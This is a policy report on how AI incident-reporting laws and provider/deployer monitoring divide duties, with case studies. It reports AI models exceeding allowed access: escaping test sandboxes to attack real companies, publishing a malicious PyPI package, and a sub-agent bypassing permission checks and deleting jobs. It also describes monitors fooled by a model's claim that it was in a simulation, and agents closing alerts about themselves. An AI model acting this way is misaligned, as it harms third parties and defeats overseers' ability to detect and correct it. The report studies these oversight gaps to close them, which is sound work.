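- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

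If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That incident must also involve particular behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

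SB 53 sets a much higher bar for reporting than the EU code does. If the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 happened today, its successful break-ins would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, and Anthropic would have five days to report it. Under SB 53, Anthropic probably wouldn't have to report it, because nothing it published suggests deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is less clear. It injured nobody, as far as is known, so OpenAI would have had to consider whether its agents had deceived it in a way that fits the fourth category. The exception for tests might not apply, because a benchmark that tests hacking isn't necessarily "designed to provoke" deception.

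New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and later amendments made it similar to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Gardhouse and colleagues observe that both state laws assign duties based on who developed the model, which avoids the EU's difficulty of classifying each use. The drawback is that large developers have most of the duties, so a smaller company with a highly capable agent may have few or none. Neither law gives a bank any duty as a deployer. The bank's staff could report a critical safety incident through California's public reporting channel, but they don't have to.

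AB 316 affects deployers more directly, though it covers liability, not monitoring. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to defendants in California civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. They can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the bank's patching agent breaks into another company's server, the bank can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. The bank can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the agent didn't cause it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

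The bank would need records to support most of those arguments. A log showing that a vendor's update had changed the agent's permissions the night before might shift much of the blame to the vendor. AB 316 therefore gives deployers a reason to keep good logs, though it doesn't require them to. Logs can also hurt the bank, because the other company's lawyers can demand them and may find that the bank ignored a warning.

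### Singapore's guidance and Europe's banking rules

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority instead issued voluntary guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. It advises organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, to limit an agent's tools and access before it starts work, require human approval at important points, introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them afterwards. It sets no deadline for reporting incidents and no penalty for ignoring the advice.

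The framework is useful mainly for its risk criteria: what data and systems an agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and whether people can reverse its actions. By these criteria, an agent with administrator passwords for a few thousand servers clearly needs close supervision. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include these criteria.

DORA, Europe's law on technology risk in finance, requires a bank to have audit rights over its suppliers, detect unusual activity in its systems, keep logs and report major incidents. The bank remains fully responsible for these duties when it uses an outside supplier. The detailed standards, which financial regulators drafted, don't set a fixed period for keeping logs, so the bank has to choose one that suits its risks.

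The bank must notify its regulator of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one a month later.

DORA doesn't treat AI as a special category. If the patching agent took down the payment system for three hours and cost the bank €150,000, the incident would probably count as major, because it would have affected a critical service and crossed two of the thresholds in the standards, which are two hours of downtime and €100,000 in costs.

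DORA is less suited to misbehaviour that causes no downtime. Successful unauthorised access to a critical system can still make an incident major, but only if the access is malicious and could lead to data losses. A thief with a stolen password easily meets that test, but it's harder to apply to an agent that finds a password and reads confidential files because it has interpreted its task too broadly. If nobody intended harm, the bank might conclude that it has nothing to report unless the incident crosses two other thresholds.

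The EU's NIS2 Directive has similar rules for important organisations in sectors such as energy and health, which must give a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. Latham & Watkins explain that in sectors with equivalent rules, the Commission proposes to limit Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Under this proposal, a power company would report most incidents involving its high-risk AI to its usual regulator.

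### Dangerous access without a high-risk use

The EU's categories correspond poorly to catastrophic risk, as the bank's two agents show. The mortgage agent reads and scores applications. It could treat thousands of people unfairly, which is a good reason to regulate it, but it can't take down the bank's network. The patching agent can run commands on every server the bank owns. From December 2027, Article 26 will require the bank to monitor the mortgage agent and keep its logs, but it probably won't require either for the patching agent.

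The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and critical digital infrastructure, but an agent that installs software updates would probably not meet the definition of a safety component, even at a power company. Under the Act's recitals, a component used solely for cybersecurity isn't a safety component. The European Union also narrowed the term in July 2026. A safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and a system meant only for automation or efficiency doesn't qualify.

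The bank might still fall under the deployer rules if its agent were a general-purpose product. Gardhouse and colleagues report that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The rule would therefore cover an agent whose supplier markets it for everything and disclaims responsibility in the small print, but not a product sold only for patching, however much access it needs.

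Classification will be uncertain in many other cases. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% didn't clearly belong to any risk category. The study dates from 2023, before the Act was final, so the share may be lower now.

The provider's duties under Article 55 concern the model. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic must consider cyberattacks and loss of control in general, including how the model behaves when it has tools. It doesn't have to know that a particular bank has given an agent administrator access, and it couldn't easily find out. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the companies that make the tools an agent uses are often outside the Act's main categories.

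Under the AI Act alone, an agent with dangerous access can have no deployer with a duty to monitor it and no provider that knows about the access. The gap is smaller for a European bank because DORA applies to all its technology. It's larger for a software company with ten employees, which may be too small for NIS2 even though its agent can push updates to thousands of customers. It's also larger for a deployer in California, where SB 53 applies only to the developer and AB 316 matters only after someone sues.

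### Reporting what the provider can't see

Suppose a thief steals the bank's API key on 1 March and uses the model to break into a hospital that day. The bank has zero data retention, so the provider deletes the prompts immediately. The hospital discovers the intrusion on 20 March. On 30 April, its investigators find the model's name in a script and contact the provider.

The provider first becomes aware of its model's involvement on 30 April, so its report is due by 5 May under the EU code. It hasn't missed a deadline, even though the attack happened two months earlier. The hospital can supply the dates and details of the harm, but the provider has no record of what the thief asked or how the model replied. The code allows for such gaps, because signatories report "to the best of their knowledge" and can note which information they don't yet have. The provider could therefore comply fully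 without being able to explain to the AI Office how the thief got past its safeguards.

The reporting deadlines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act also start when the developer discovers or determines that an incident has occurred. Under all three laws, a provider that sees less will tend to have fewer incidents to report. A regulator therefore can't tell from a low number of reports alone whether a model is safe or its provider knows little about what customers do with it.

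Standard retention wouldn't have helped much in this example. The provider would normally have deleted the prompts by 31 March, a month before the investigators called. It would still have them only if its systems had flagged the activity, in which case it might have known about the attack already. Retention helps with late discoveries only if it lasts longer than victims take to notice, and the hospital's investigators took 60 days to identify the model.

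A provider can't simply choose to know nothing, though, because Article 55 requires it to keep track of incidents as well as report them. Signatories to the code have to review sources such as police reports, news stories and incident databases, and tell customers and other outsiders how to report an incident. The code also defines "appropriate" monitoring by reference to best practice and the state of the art. If systems like EFS and PSP work and become common, the Commission could argue that a provider without one has fallen below that standard. That reading is plausible, but the code doesn't mention either system or require anything like them.

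Agents make it harder to establish what caused a harm, even when the records exist. The cause may be the model, a tool, a setting at the bank or some combination of them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the information needed to identify the cause is often spread over several companies. In the patching job, neither the provider nor the bank could write a convincing root-cause analysis from its own records alone.

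### Does the deployer have to tell the provider?

None of these laws generally requires a deployer to tell the company that developed its model about an incident. The closest duty is in Article 26, which requires deployers to inform the "provider" of a high-risk system, but "provider" there means the supplier of the whole AI system, not the developer of the model inside it. If the bank bought its mortgage agent from a vendor, it would have to tell the vendor. The vendor would report to the authorities under Article 73, but that article doesn't require it to tell Anthropic or OpenAI.

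If the bank built the mortgage agent itself, it would be both supplier and deployer. It would have to report a serious incident to the authorities, but the "provider" it had to inform would be itself. The bank would clearly have to inform the model's developer only if it used a complete agent from that developer, such as Claude Managed Agents, for a high-risk purpose that the developer had allowed.

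The EU code requires the model providers that sign it to make reporting easier for their customers, but it can't oblige customers to report, because they haven't signed it. Under DORA and NIS2, a bank or power company reports to a regulator rather than to the model provider. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts go somewhat further by requiring customers to report unauthorised use of their accounts. A bank would therefore have to report a stolen key if it noticed the theft, but not necessarily an agent that misbehaved under the bank's own login.

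Only the developer can fix the model for every company that uses it. If an agent at the bank disables its own logging to finish a job, the same model may well do so at other companies. But the bank can report the event to its banking regulator within 24 hours and fully comply with DORA without the developer ever hearing about it.

### Do log-keeping duties conflict with zero retention?

The six-month rule for high-risk systems is usually compatible with ZDR. The rule applies to the system's logs and to the companies that control them, the deployer and the system's supplier. A model developer that only answers API requests is neither. The bank could have ZDR with OpenAI and still comply with the rule by keeping the mortgage agent's logs on its own servers for six months. Relying instead on the provider's standard 30-day retention would leave the bank five months short.

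A deployer could break the law by treating the provider's monitoring store as its official log. If the bank set its EFS storage to delete records after seven days and kept no other log of a high-risk agent, it would breach the six-month rule once that rule applied. Keeping records too long could also be unlawful, because European privacy law still limits how long the bank may hold applicants' personal data. The sensible solution is probably to keep a log of the agent's actions for at least six months and delete the full text of the conversations sooner, if the actions alone are enough to show what happened.

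None of these duties covers the model's full reasoning, which the bank never receives and so can't log. The provider doesn't have to keep logs for the bank's system, and under ZDR it normally deletes the reasoning along with everything else. If the bank's agent falsified a compliance report, the bank could have every log the law requires and still lack the best available evidence of whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

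## Where does neither party notice dangerous behaviour?

A provider and a bank can both do everything their contracts and the law require and still miss an attack or an agent that has gone wrong. Usually some record exists, but it may be split between companies or belong to somebody with no reason to read it. Sometimes there is no record because of an exemption. Some of these gaps caused documented incidents in 2026, while others are so far only predictable from how companies have arranged their monitoring.

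| Cause | What nobody works out | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each party assumes the other is watching | That a safeguard both rely on has failed | Several developers' models entered real systems during tests |
| Code does the harm after the model's part is over | That the code came from an agent | One of those tests |
| The work goes to several providers | That separate accounts belong to one project | Mostly arithmetic, plus an accidental case |
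| A vendor stands between provider and users | Who is behind a request | Contractors misused an Anthropic API key |
| An exemption switches off checks or logs | That anything happened | Two cases inside Anthropic |
| Alerts go to the person or firm under suspicion | That the alert was true | No documented case |
| Alerts are too thin, or too often false, to act on | Which alert is real | Filters and reviewers at Anthropic discarded true ones |

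### Each party assumes the other is watching

The best-documented cases come from safety tests. Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack, and often hire an outside firm to build the test. One such firm, Irregular, simulates company networks in which a model has to find hidden text, an exercise called capture the flag. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached the open internet during Irregular's tests and attacked real systems.

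Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that Irregular's machines were online. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) quotes a source who said the developers and Irregular "weren't fully aligned" on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

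| Control | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The test network's internet connection | Irregular | It was open by mistake |
| The name of the fictional target | Irregular | In one test it matched a real company's domain |
| The model's instructions | Anthropic | They stated that there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look |
| Classifiers against hacking | Anthropic | Anthropic had turned them off to measure the model's full ability |
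| Transcripts and network logs | Both | Neither company reviewed them thoroughly enough |
| Defences of the real systems | The organisations attacked | At least two of them noticed nothing |

Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI had announced on 21 July that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its records two days later, reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by 24 July, the earliest from April. In the most damaging one, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted login details from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything.

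The search also missed an incident. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious.

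Google's three cases date from May. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Gemini guessed passwords to enter one protected system and used login details it had found in a public repository to enter the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it realised that the company was real. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

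The companies have since changed their procedures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now runs a real-time classifier on its own tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must commit to checking that the test environment is isolated before every test, telling the model what is in scope, and monitoring it continuously.

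Irregular's promises are vaguer. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes plans to agree each test's setup with the customer in writing, recheck fictional names against real domains, and have people review more of what the models do. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" and that it also had no dates or criteria for verifying the improvements.

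A test by Britain's AISI went wrong in a different way, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AISI ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on its own initiative. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. AISI disclosed this on 4 August. Anthropic had still not reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report ten days later, so AISI knew more than Anthropic did about what Anthropic's model had done.

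A bank and its AI provider could each rely on the other to catch dangerous behaviour. The bank might give its patching agent wide network access because it trusts the provider's classifiers to stop an attack. The provider might see the agent scanning the network and assume that the bank's security team is supervising it. The standard contracts don't clearly require either of them to check what the agent is doing.

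### Code that runs after the model has finished

In a minute, a model can write a program that runs for months. The provider sees the model write it, but only whoever runs the program has records of what it does later.

In one of Irregular's tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's login details to a place where the model could collect them, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Mythos 5 had not targeted the company and didn't know the company existed when it published the package.

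Anthropic's transcript contained the model's work on the package. The owners of the 15 systems could have seen a package install itself, but had no obvious reason to connect it with an AI model. The package was removed by PyPI's automated security checks, the first control that worked, which neither the provider nor the tester ran.

The transcript also contained the break-in at the security company, but only because the model was still running when the stolen login details arrived. If it had stopped after the upload succeeded, the transcript would have ended there, and Anthropic would have had to ask PyPI and the 15 owners what happened next.

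Suppose the bank's patching agent writes a script that deletes old backups every Sunday. Four months later, an engineer moves some current backups into the same folder, and the script deletes them. The bank's process log shows a scheduled job under a service account, and the provider has by then deleted its copy of the conversation. Unless the bank recorded which agent created the script, nobody will trace the loss to the agent or look for similar scripts.

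Checking code as the model writes it helps if the code is openly malicious. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents from its first search, including the PyPI package. But there would be no reason for the classifiers to block the backup script, because it was harmless when the agent wrote it.

### Work spread over several providers

In the earlier calculation, 28 suspicious requests to one provider raised the odds that an account was harmful from 1 to a million to slightly better than even. If the same requests are split evenly among four providers, each sees only seven. Multiplying the odds by 1.65 seven times raises them by a factor of about 33, so each provider's odds reach only 33 to a million, or about 1 in 30,000.

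No provider could sensibly act on that, because it would have to check roughly 30,000 innocent accounts for every harmful one. At 20 minutes an account, finding each harmful account would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people.

The evidence still exists, though. If the four providers multiplied their factors together, 33 × 33 × 33 × 33, they would get about 1.2 million, which brings the odds back to slightly better than even. They wouldn't have to exchange any prompts, because each would need to share only its factor of 33. (They couldn't simply multiply their final odds, since that would count the initial odds of 1 to a million four times.)

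But the providers would first have to know which four accounts belong together, and each provider has millions of accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues analysed this problem of unlinkable identities, which is harder here because the accounts are at rival companies. The calculation also assumes, as before, that the 28 requests are independent evidence.

The gap is narrower if all the requests come from one deployer. A bank whose agent uses models from four providers, for example, can log all 28 requests at its own gateway. But if the person misusing the models is the deployer, or is using keys stolen from several companies, no honest party has a record of all the requests.

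No published case involves an attacker whose requests looked harmless to each of several providers but would have been incriminating if combined. An accident in Irregular's tests is a partial substitute for such a case. Irregular reports that models from a few of its customers attacked the same real domain because it shared a name with the tests' fictional target. Each developer had only its own transcripts, in which the attack was extremely rare. Irregular could have compared all the transcripts, but it didn't notice the pattern either until a customer raised the matter.

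Public disclosure eventually served as a shared monitor. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular told the other developers. Google therefore seems to have learned in July about break-ins from May because two of its competitors had examined their own failures. Providers also use public disclosure to share information about deliberate misuse. Anthropic (2026) hopes that its September threat report will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Such disclosure is slow, since that report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted as early as December 2025.

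### A vendor between the provider and the users

When an application vendor sends all its clients' traffic through one account, a user who misuses the model can look to the provider like a small part of a large, respectable account. The same user can look like an ordinary customer to the vendor, which may never read the conversations.

The closest documented case involves companies that Anthropic pays to label data, not companies that sell products built on Claude. The labelling companies' contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a few of these contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, then used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable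 models, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed off the access the same day, so the delay was in noticing the problem. After reviewing its logs of the contractors' conversations, Anthropic thought the risk that they had sought help with biological weapons was low.

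The case shows that a provider can fail to notice misuse through a vendor even when it chose the vendor and owns the models. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens with commercial products. A vendor with forty corporate clients has business reasons to watch for stolen keys, but the provider has less influence over how the vendor vets its users.

### Exemptions that switch off the checks or the logs

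Monitoring systems have exemptions because security teams need to test attacks, staff need to try unreleased models, and some customers have legal reasons to keep no records. Both the provider and the enterprise can miss dangerous behaviour when an exemption covers more people than intended and also removes the record that would reveal the mistake.

In one example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on these platforms, and most of these users could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but Anthropic says many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

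The cause was a setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and the logging of classifier flags, so no dangerous request could reach a reviewer. From the outside, a platform in this state looks the same as one that nobody is misusing, because neither produces alerts.

Anthropic now says that its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

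Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen what the users had written, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

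This is fairly reassuring about the 133 million exchanges, although the result depends on how well Sonnet 5 picked out the dangerous ones. It is less reassuring about everything else, because Anthropic concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. There would have been nothing to reread if the platforms had also been exempt from storing content, as customers with zero data retention are.

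The same report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the normal permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many other jobs on the cluster, and people noticed because the jobs were gone.

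Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because there is no record of what the sub-agent was doing or why. If the sub-agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, there might have been no visible damage and no investigation.

New blocking controls would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks. By the end of August, Anthropic had also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents on its strongest models. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

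Sampling can have much the same effect as an exemption. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitor read only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the incidents in Irregular's and AISI's tests occurred. If the monitor picks individual requests at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of reading any part of a 200-request job, and the request it reads may well look ordinary. If it picks whole jobs at random, it has a one-in-500 chance of reading a given job.

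A bank can have an unlogged agent even if it has granted no one an exemption. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, warns that when a company refuses requests to use agents, employees adopt them anyway, with "zero telemetry" and usually no off switch. If an employee connects a personal account to the bank's files, the provider sees only an individual customer. The bank might see a connection to the provider in its network logs, but not what the agent did with the files. Neither company is likely to realise that the bank has become a deployer.

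### Alerts that go to the suspect

EFS and PSP both leave it to the customer to investigate alerts, which makes sense if the customer is the victim. The risk report mentions real attacks in which someone used a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, employees or clients. Anthropic caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

Sending alerts to the enterprise fails if the suspect works on the team that receives them. A security engineer who misuses the patching agent may also be the person who closes alerts about it. At a company with ten employees, the suspect may be the only administrator. If the whole company is a front for an attacker, the provider's alert goes to the attacker, who learns that the monitor works.

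No suspect is publicly known to have buried an alert from either system. That isn't strong evidence of safety, since EFS reached public beta only in November 2026 and a successful cover-up would not make the news. In a loosely comparable case, Irregular investigated its own tests after its environment failed, decided what to publish about the failure, and left out the number of incidents.

Companies increasingly use AI to sort security alerts. If the bank's agent could close tickets in the system that receives Safety Cases, it might close one about its own behaviour, even without intending to deceive anybody. An agent told to clear a backlog could dismiss the case along with fifty routine tickets, and the provider would never know.

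### Alerts that are too thin or too often wrong

Even an honest recipient may be unable to act on an alert that leaves out the conversation when fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, as in the earlier calculation.

Irregular had a version of this problem in its tests. The models were supposed to hack simulated companies, so almost everything they did looked like an attack. Irregular says most existing monitoring tools flag these legitimate actions. It also says a model went outside the test in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps. Even if a monitor flagged only 1% of the legitimate runs, it would raise at least 100 false alerts for each run in which a model went outside the test.

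Critics found this a weak excuse. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved the problem before selling its services. His criticism is fair, particularly since a check for unexpected internet connections would not have needed to judge the model's behaviour. But the bank has a milder version of the same problem. Its patching agent searches for vulnerable machines and changes system files all day, so a monitor has to distinguish authorised work from very similar unauthorised work.

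Companies usually respond to false alarms by adding a filter, which also removes some true alarms. Anthropic's internal monitoring has such a filter as its second stage. From the figures in the risk report, thezvi calculates that this filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185 but also discards most of the true positives in two cases. Anthropic's researchers then review only about 50 agent runs a week by hand, so they could not keep up without some filter.

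Human reviewers make similar mistakes. In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated checks flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. The company later found that reviewers had dismissed some true flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. These reviewers could examine the whole environment and worked for the company that their mistakes would harm. A bank employee who receives a short alert after a hundred false alarms is unlikely to do better, although the bank's knowledge of its own systems would help.

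A monitor can also fail to raise an alert even when it has the full transcript. When Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on transcripts of the earlier incidents, they caught all of them except the PyPI attack. In that transcript, the model had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Records of the package running on 15 real systems would have contradicted the model's claim, but they were not in the transcript. This is a good reason to compare transcripts with independent logs, which in an enterprise usually belong to the deployer.

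### What tests and internal use can show about enterprises

None of these incidents happened at an ordinary corporate customer. They show that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens at banks or hospitals.

The tests were unusually likely to produce harmful behaviour because the models were told to break into something, had no classifiers to stop them and, in some cases, could not finish the task as intended. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That rate is not a suitable estimate for an agent that installs patches. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. It also found that the classifiers in Claude Code's "auto mode", which block dangerous actions, would have stopped two of the three main incidents.

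That is plausible, but Anthropic later revised its first explanation of these incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude had disregarded evidence that it wasn't in one and had acted recklessly. It based this conclusion partly on rerunning the models with altered evidence and examining their internal activity. A bank can't do either, and it doesn't receive the full reasoning that misled Anthropic at first.

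The failure to notice applies to ordinary deployments more than the models' behaviour does. Anthropic and Irregular are specialists who knew that the models were dangerous enough to need testing. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time to intervene, yet the companies took months to discover what had happened. An ordinary deployer has less expertise and less reason to expect an attack from its own software.

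Anthropic had also kept its test transcripts, an advantage that most enterprises and their providers lack. It found the January incident in August. A 30-day retention rule would have deleted those transcripts by early March, and under zero data retention they would never have been stored. Either policy would also have made the larger search of 481 million transcripts impossible.

In other respects, a bank may be better protected. Irregular says the real domain that several models attacked lacked common security practices, so most of the leading models could easily exploit it. A bank has people and software monitoring its servers, and it would quickly notice if its payment system stopped. But this monitoring protects the bank's own systems much better than anyone else's. If the bank's agent quietly entered a small supplier's network, the bank's alarms might not go off, and the supplier might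 not have any.

Anthropic's internal cases are also hard to compare with enterprise deployments. Anthropic was both provider and deployer of the unlogged agent, so no contract or privacy rule kept the two sets of records apart. The agent still escaped notice, so putting all the monitoring in one company would not close the gap. An enterprise can have the same incomplete logging, as well as records split between firms. But an AI developer probably runs far more experimental agents than a bank does, with looser permissions.

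These accounts also come mainly from the companies responsible. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR, which evaluates AI models, but they worked only from the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. More independent evidence may follow. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR had been given this access. METR also has a separate agreement to investigate the four test incidents, with access to transcripts and employees. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

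Without waiting for those findings, a bank can list the machines its agent may access, enforce the list in the network and set an alarm for any attempt to go beyond it. Anthropic's prompts in the tests didn't limit where the models could look, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out in a note for organisations that deploy agents. Anthropic now requires comparable measures of the firms that test its models with reduced safeguards, but it has said that the requirements don't apply to customers using safeguarded models such as Fable 5.

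## How should the duties be divided?

Anthropic can tell an outside testing firm how to isolate a model because it hires the firm and can take the work elsewhere. The standard contracts set no such conditions for a customer such as a bank, and people disagree about what conditions they should set. Some would let the provider make the final decisions because it knows the model, while others would leave them to the deployer because it controls what the agent can reach. An industry coalition has proposed dividing the duties by layers of technology, and several policy researchers want an outside body to pool what the companies know.

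### The provider's claim

A provider tests its model before any customer uses it and then sees traffic from thousands of customers. It is also the only company that can retrain the model, so one fix can protect every customer. Norhashim's *Responsibility for AI* summarises a roundtable held by the research programme AI Singapore, which made the similar point that developers are often best placed to make systemic changes after a systemic failure.

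Only the provider can make some decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed its newest model to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A bank could not have made that decision because it did not have the model.

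The case for relying on the provider to monitor weakens once the model is in use. The provider can't tell an approved network scan from an attack without seeing the bank's ticket for the scan. It also has a reason to hesitate before suspending a large customer, because it would lose revenue.

A government can overrule the provider. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts how the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic disputed the decision, describing the trigger as a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. A bank whose patching agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost its model for 18 days, however well it had supervised the agent.

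### The deployer's claim

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) makes the fullest case for the deployer. Wang accepts that providers should limit what their models can do, but argues that this doesn't entitle them to decide whether a particular action may go ahead inside a company. Wang would leave that decision to the organisation that authorises the action, builds it into its work and answers for the result.

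Wang rates the two approaches on six criteria.

| Criterion | Provider has final authority | Deployer has final authority |
|---|---|---|
| The party that decides bears the consequences | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| It knows the local circumstances | Moderate | Strong |
| The arrangement works across several suppliers' systems | Weak | Strong |
| It leaves a usable record of who approved what | Moderate | Strong |
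| It can see dangerous capabilities early | Strong | Moderate |
| It avoids concentrating power | Weak | Strong |

In one of Wang's examples, which is close to the patching agent, an agent changes a production system. The provider sees a command, but the company knows which services depend on that system, whether it can undo the change, whether the change falls within an agreed maintenance window and who has to approve it. Wang makes the same argument about sending files to an outside partner and giving someone temporary administrator rights.

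Wang also answers several objections. One is that deployers vary in competence, so leaving decisions to them could produce uneven safeguards. Wang replies that providers can set minimum safeguards, but a uniform rule still can't establish whether a particular bank's transfer had the right approval. Another is that deployers may be unable to see a model's hidden weaknesses. Wang takes this as a reason for providers to disclose more and send better warnings, but not to take over the decision. Some companies may also prefer to outsource the whole problem, but Wang points out that their regulators will still ask them what happened.

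The hardest objection concerns catastrophic risk. Wang concedes that a provider may be the only company able to detect a dangerous capability in time, so it should control whether to release the model and may deserve an emergency veto. Wang concludes that the provider should decide whether a capability is available at all, and the deployer should decide whether a specific action may proceed. If an action raises both questions, the provider and deployer must both agree.

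This is sensible, but Wang says least about the category that the bank's agent falls into. An agent with administrator passwords for thousands of servers raises both concerns on every job. Wang doesn't work out what happens when the bank approves an action and the provider objects, or how long either may take to decide.

The score of five criteria to one is also less decisive than it looks, because seeing dangerous capabilities early could easily outweigh the other five if the harm is large enough. Much of the argument also depends on the first criterion, which assumes that the deployer suffers when things go wrong. But if the bank's agent breaks into a payroll company, most of the harm falls on that company and the people whose records it holds.

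Wang's opponents may not hold the view Wang attacks. The paper's main examples of the provider's side are Amodei's essays and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but as Wang describes them, they cover testing, release and export controls, not a right to approve a bank's patches. The two sides therefore disagree less than the paper suggests.

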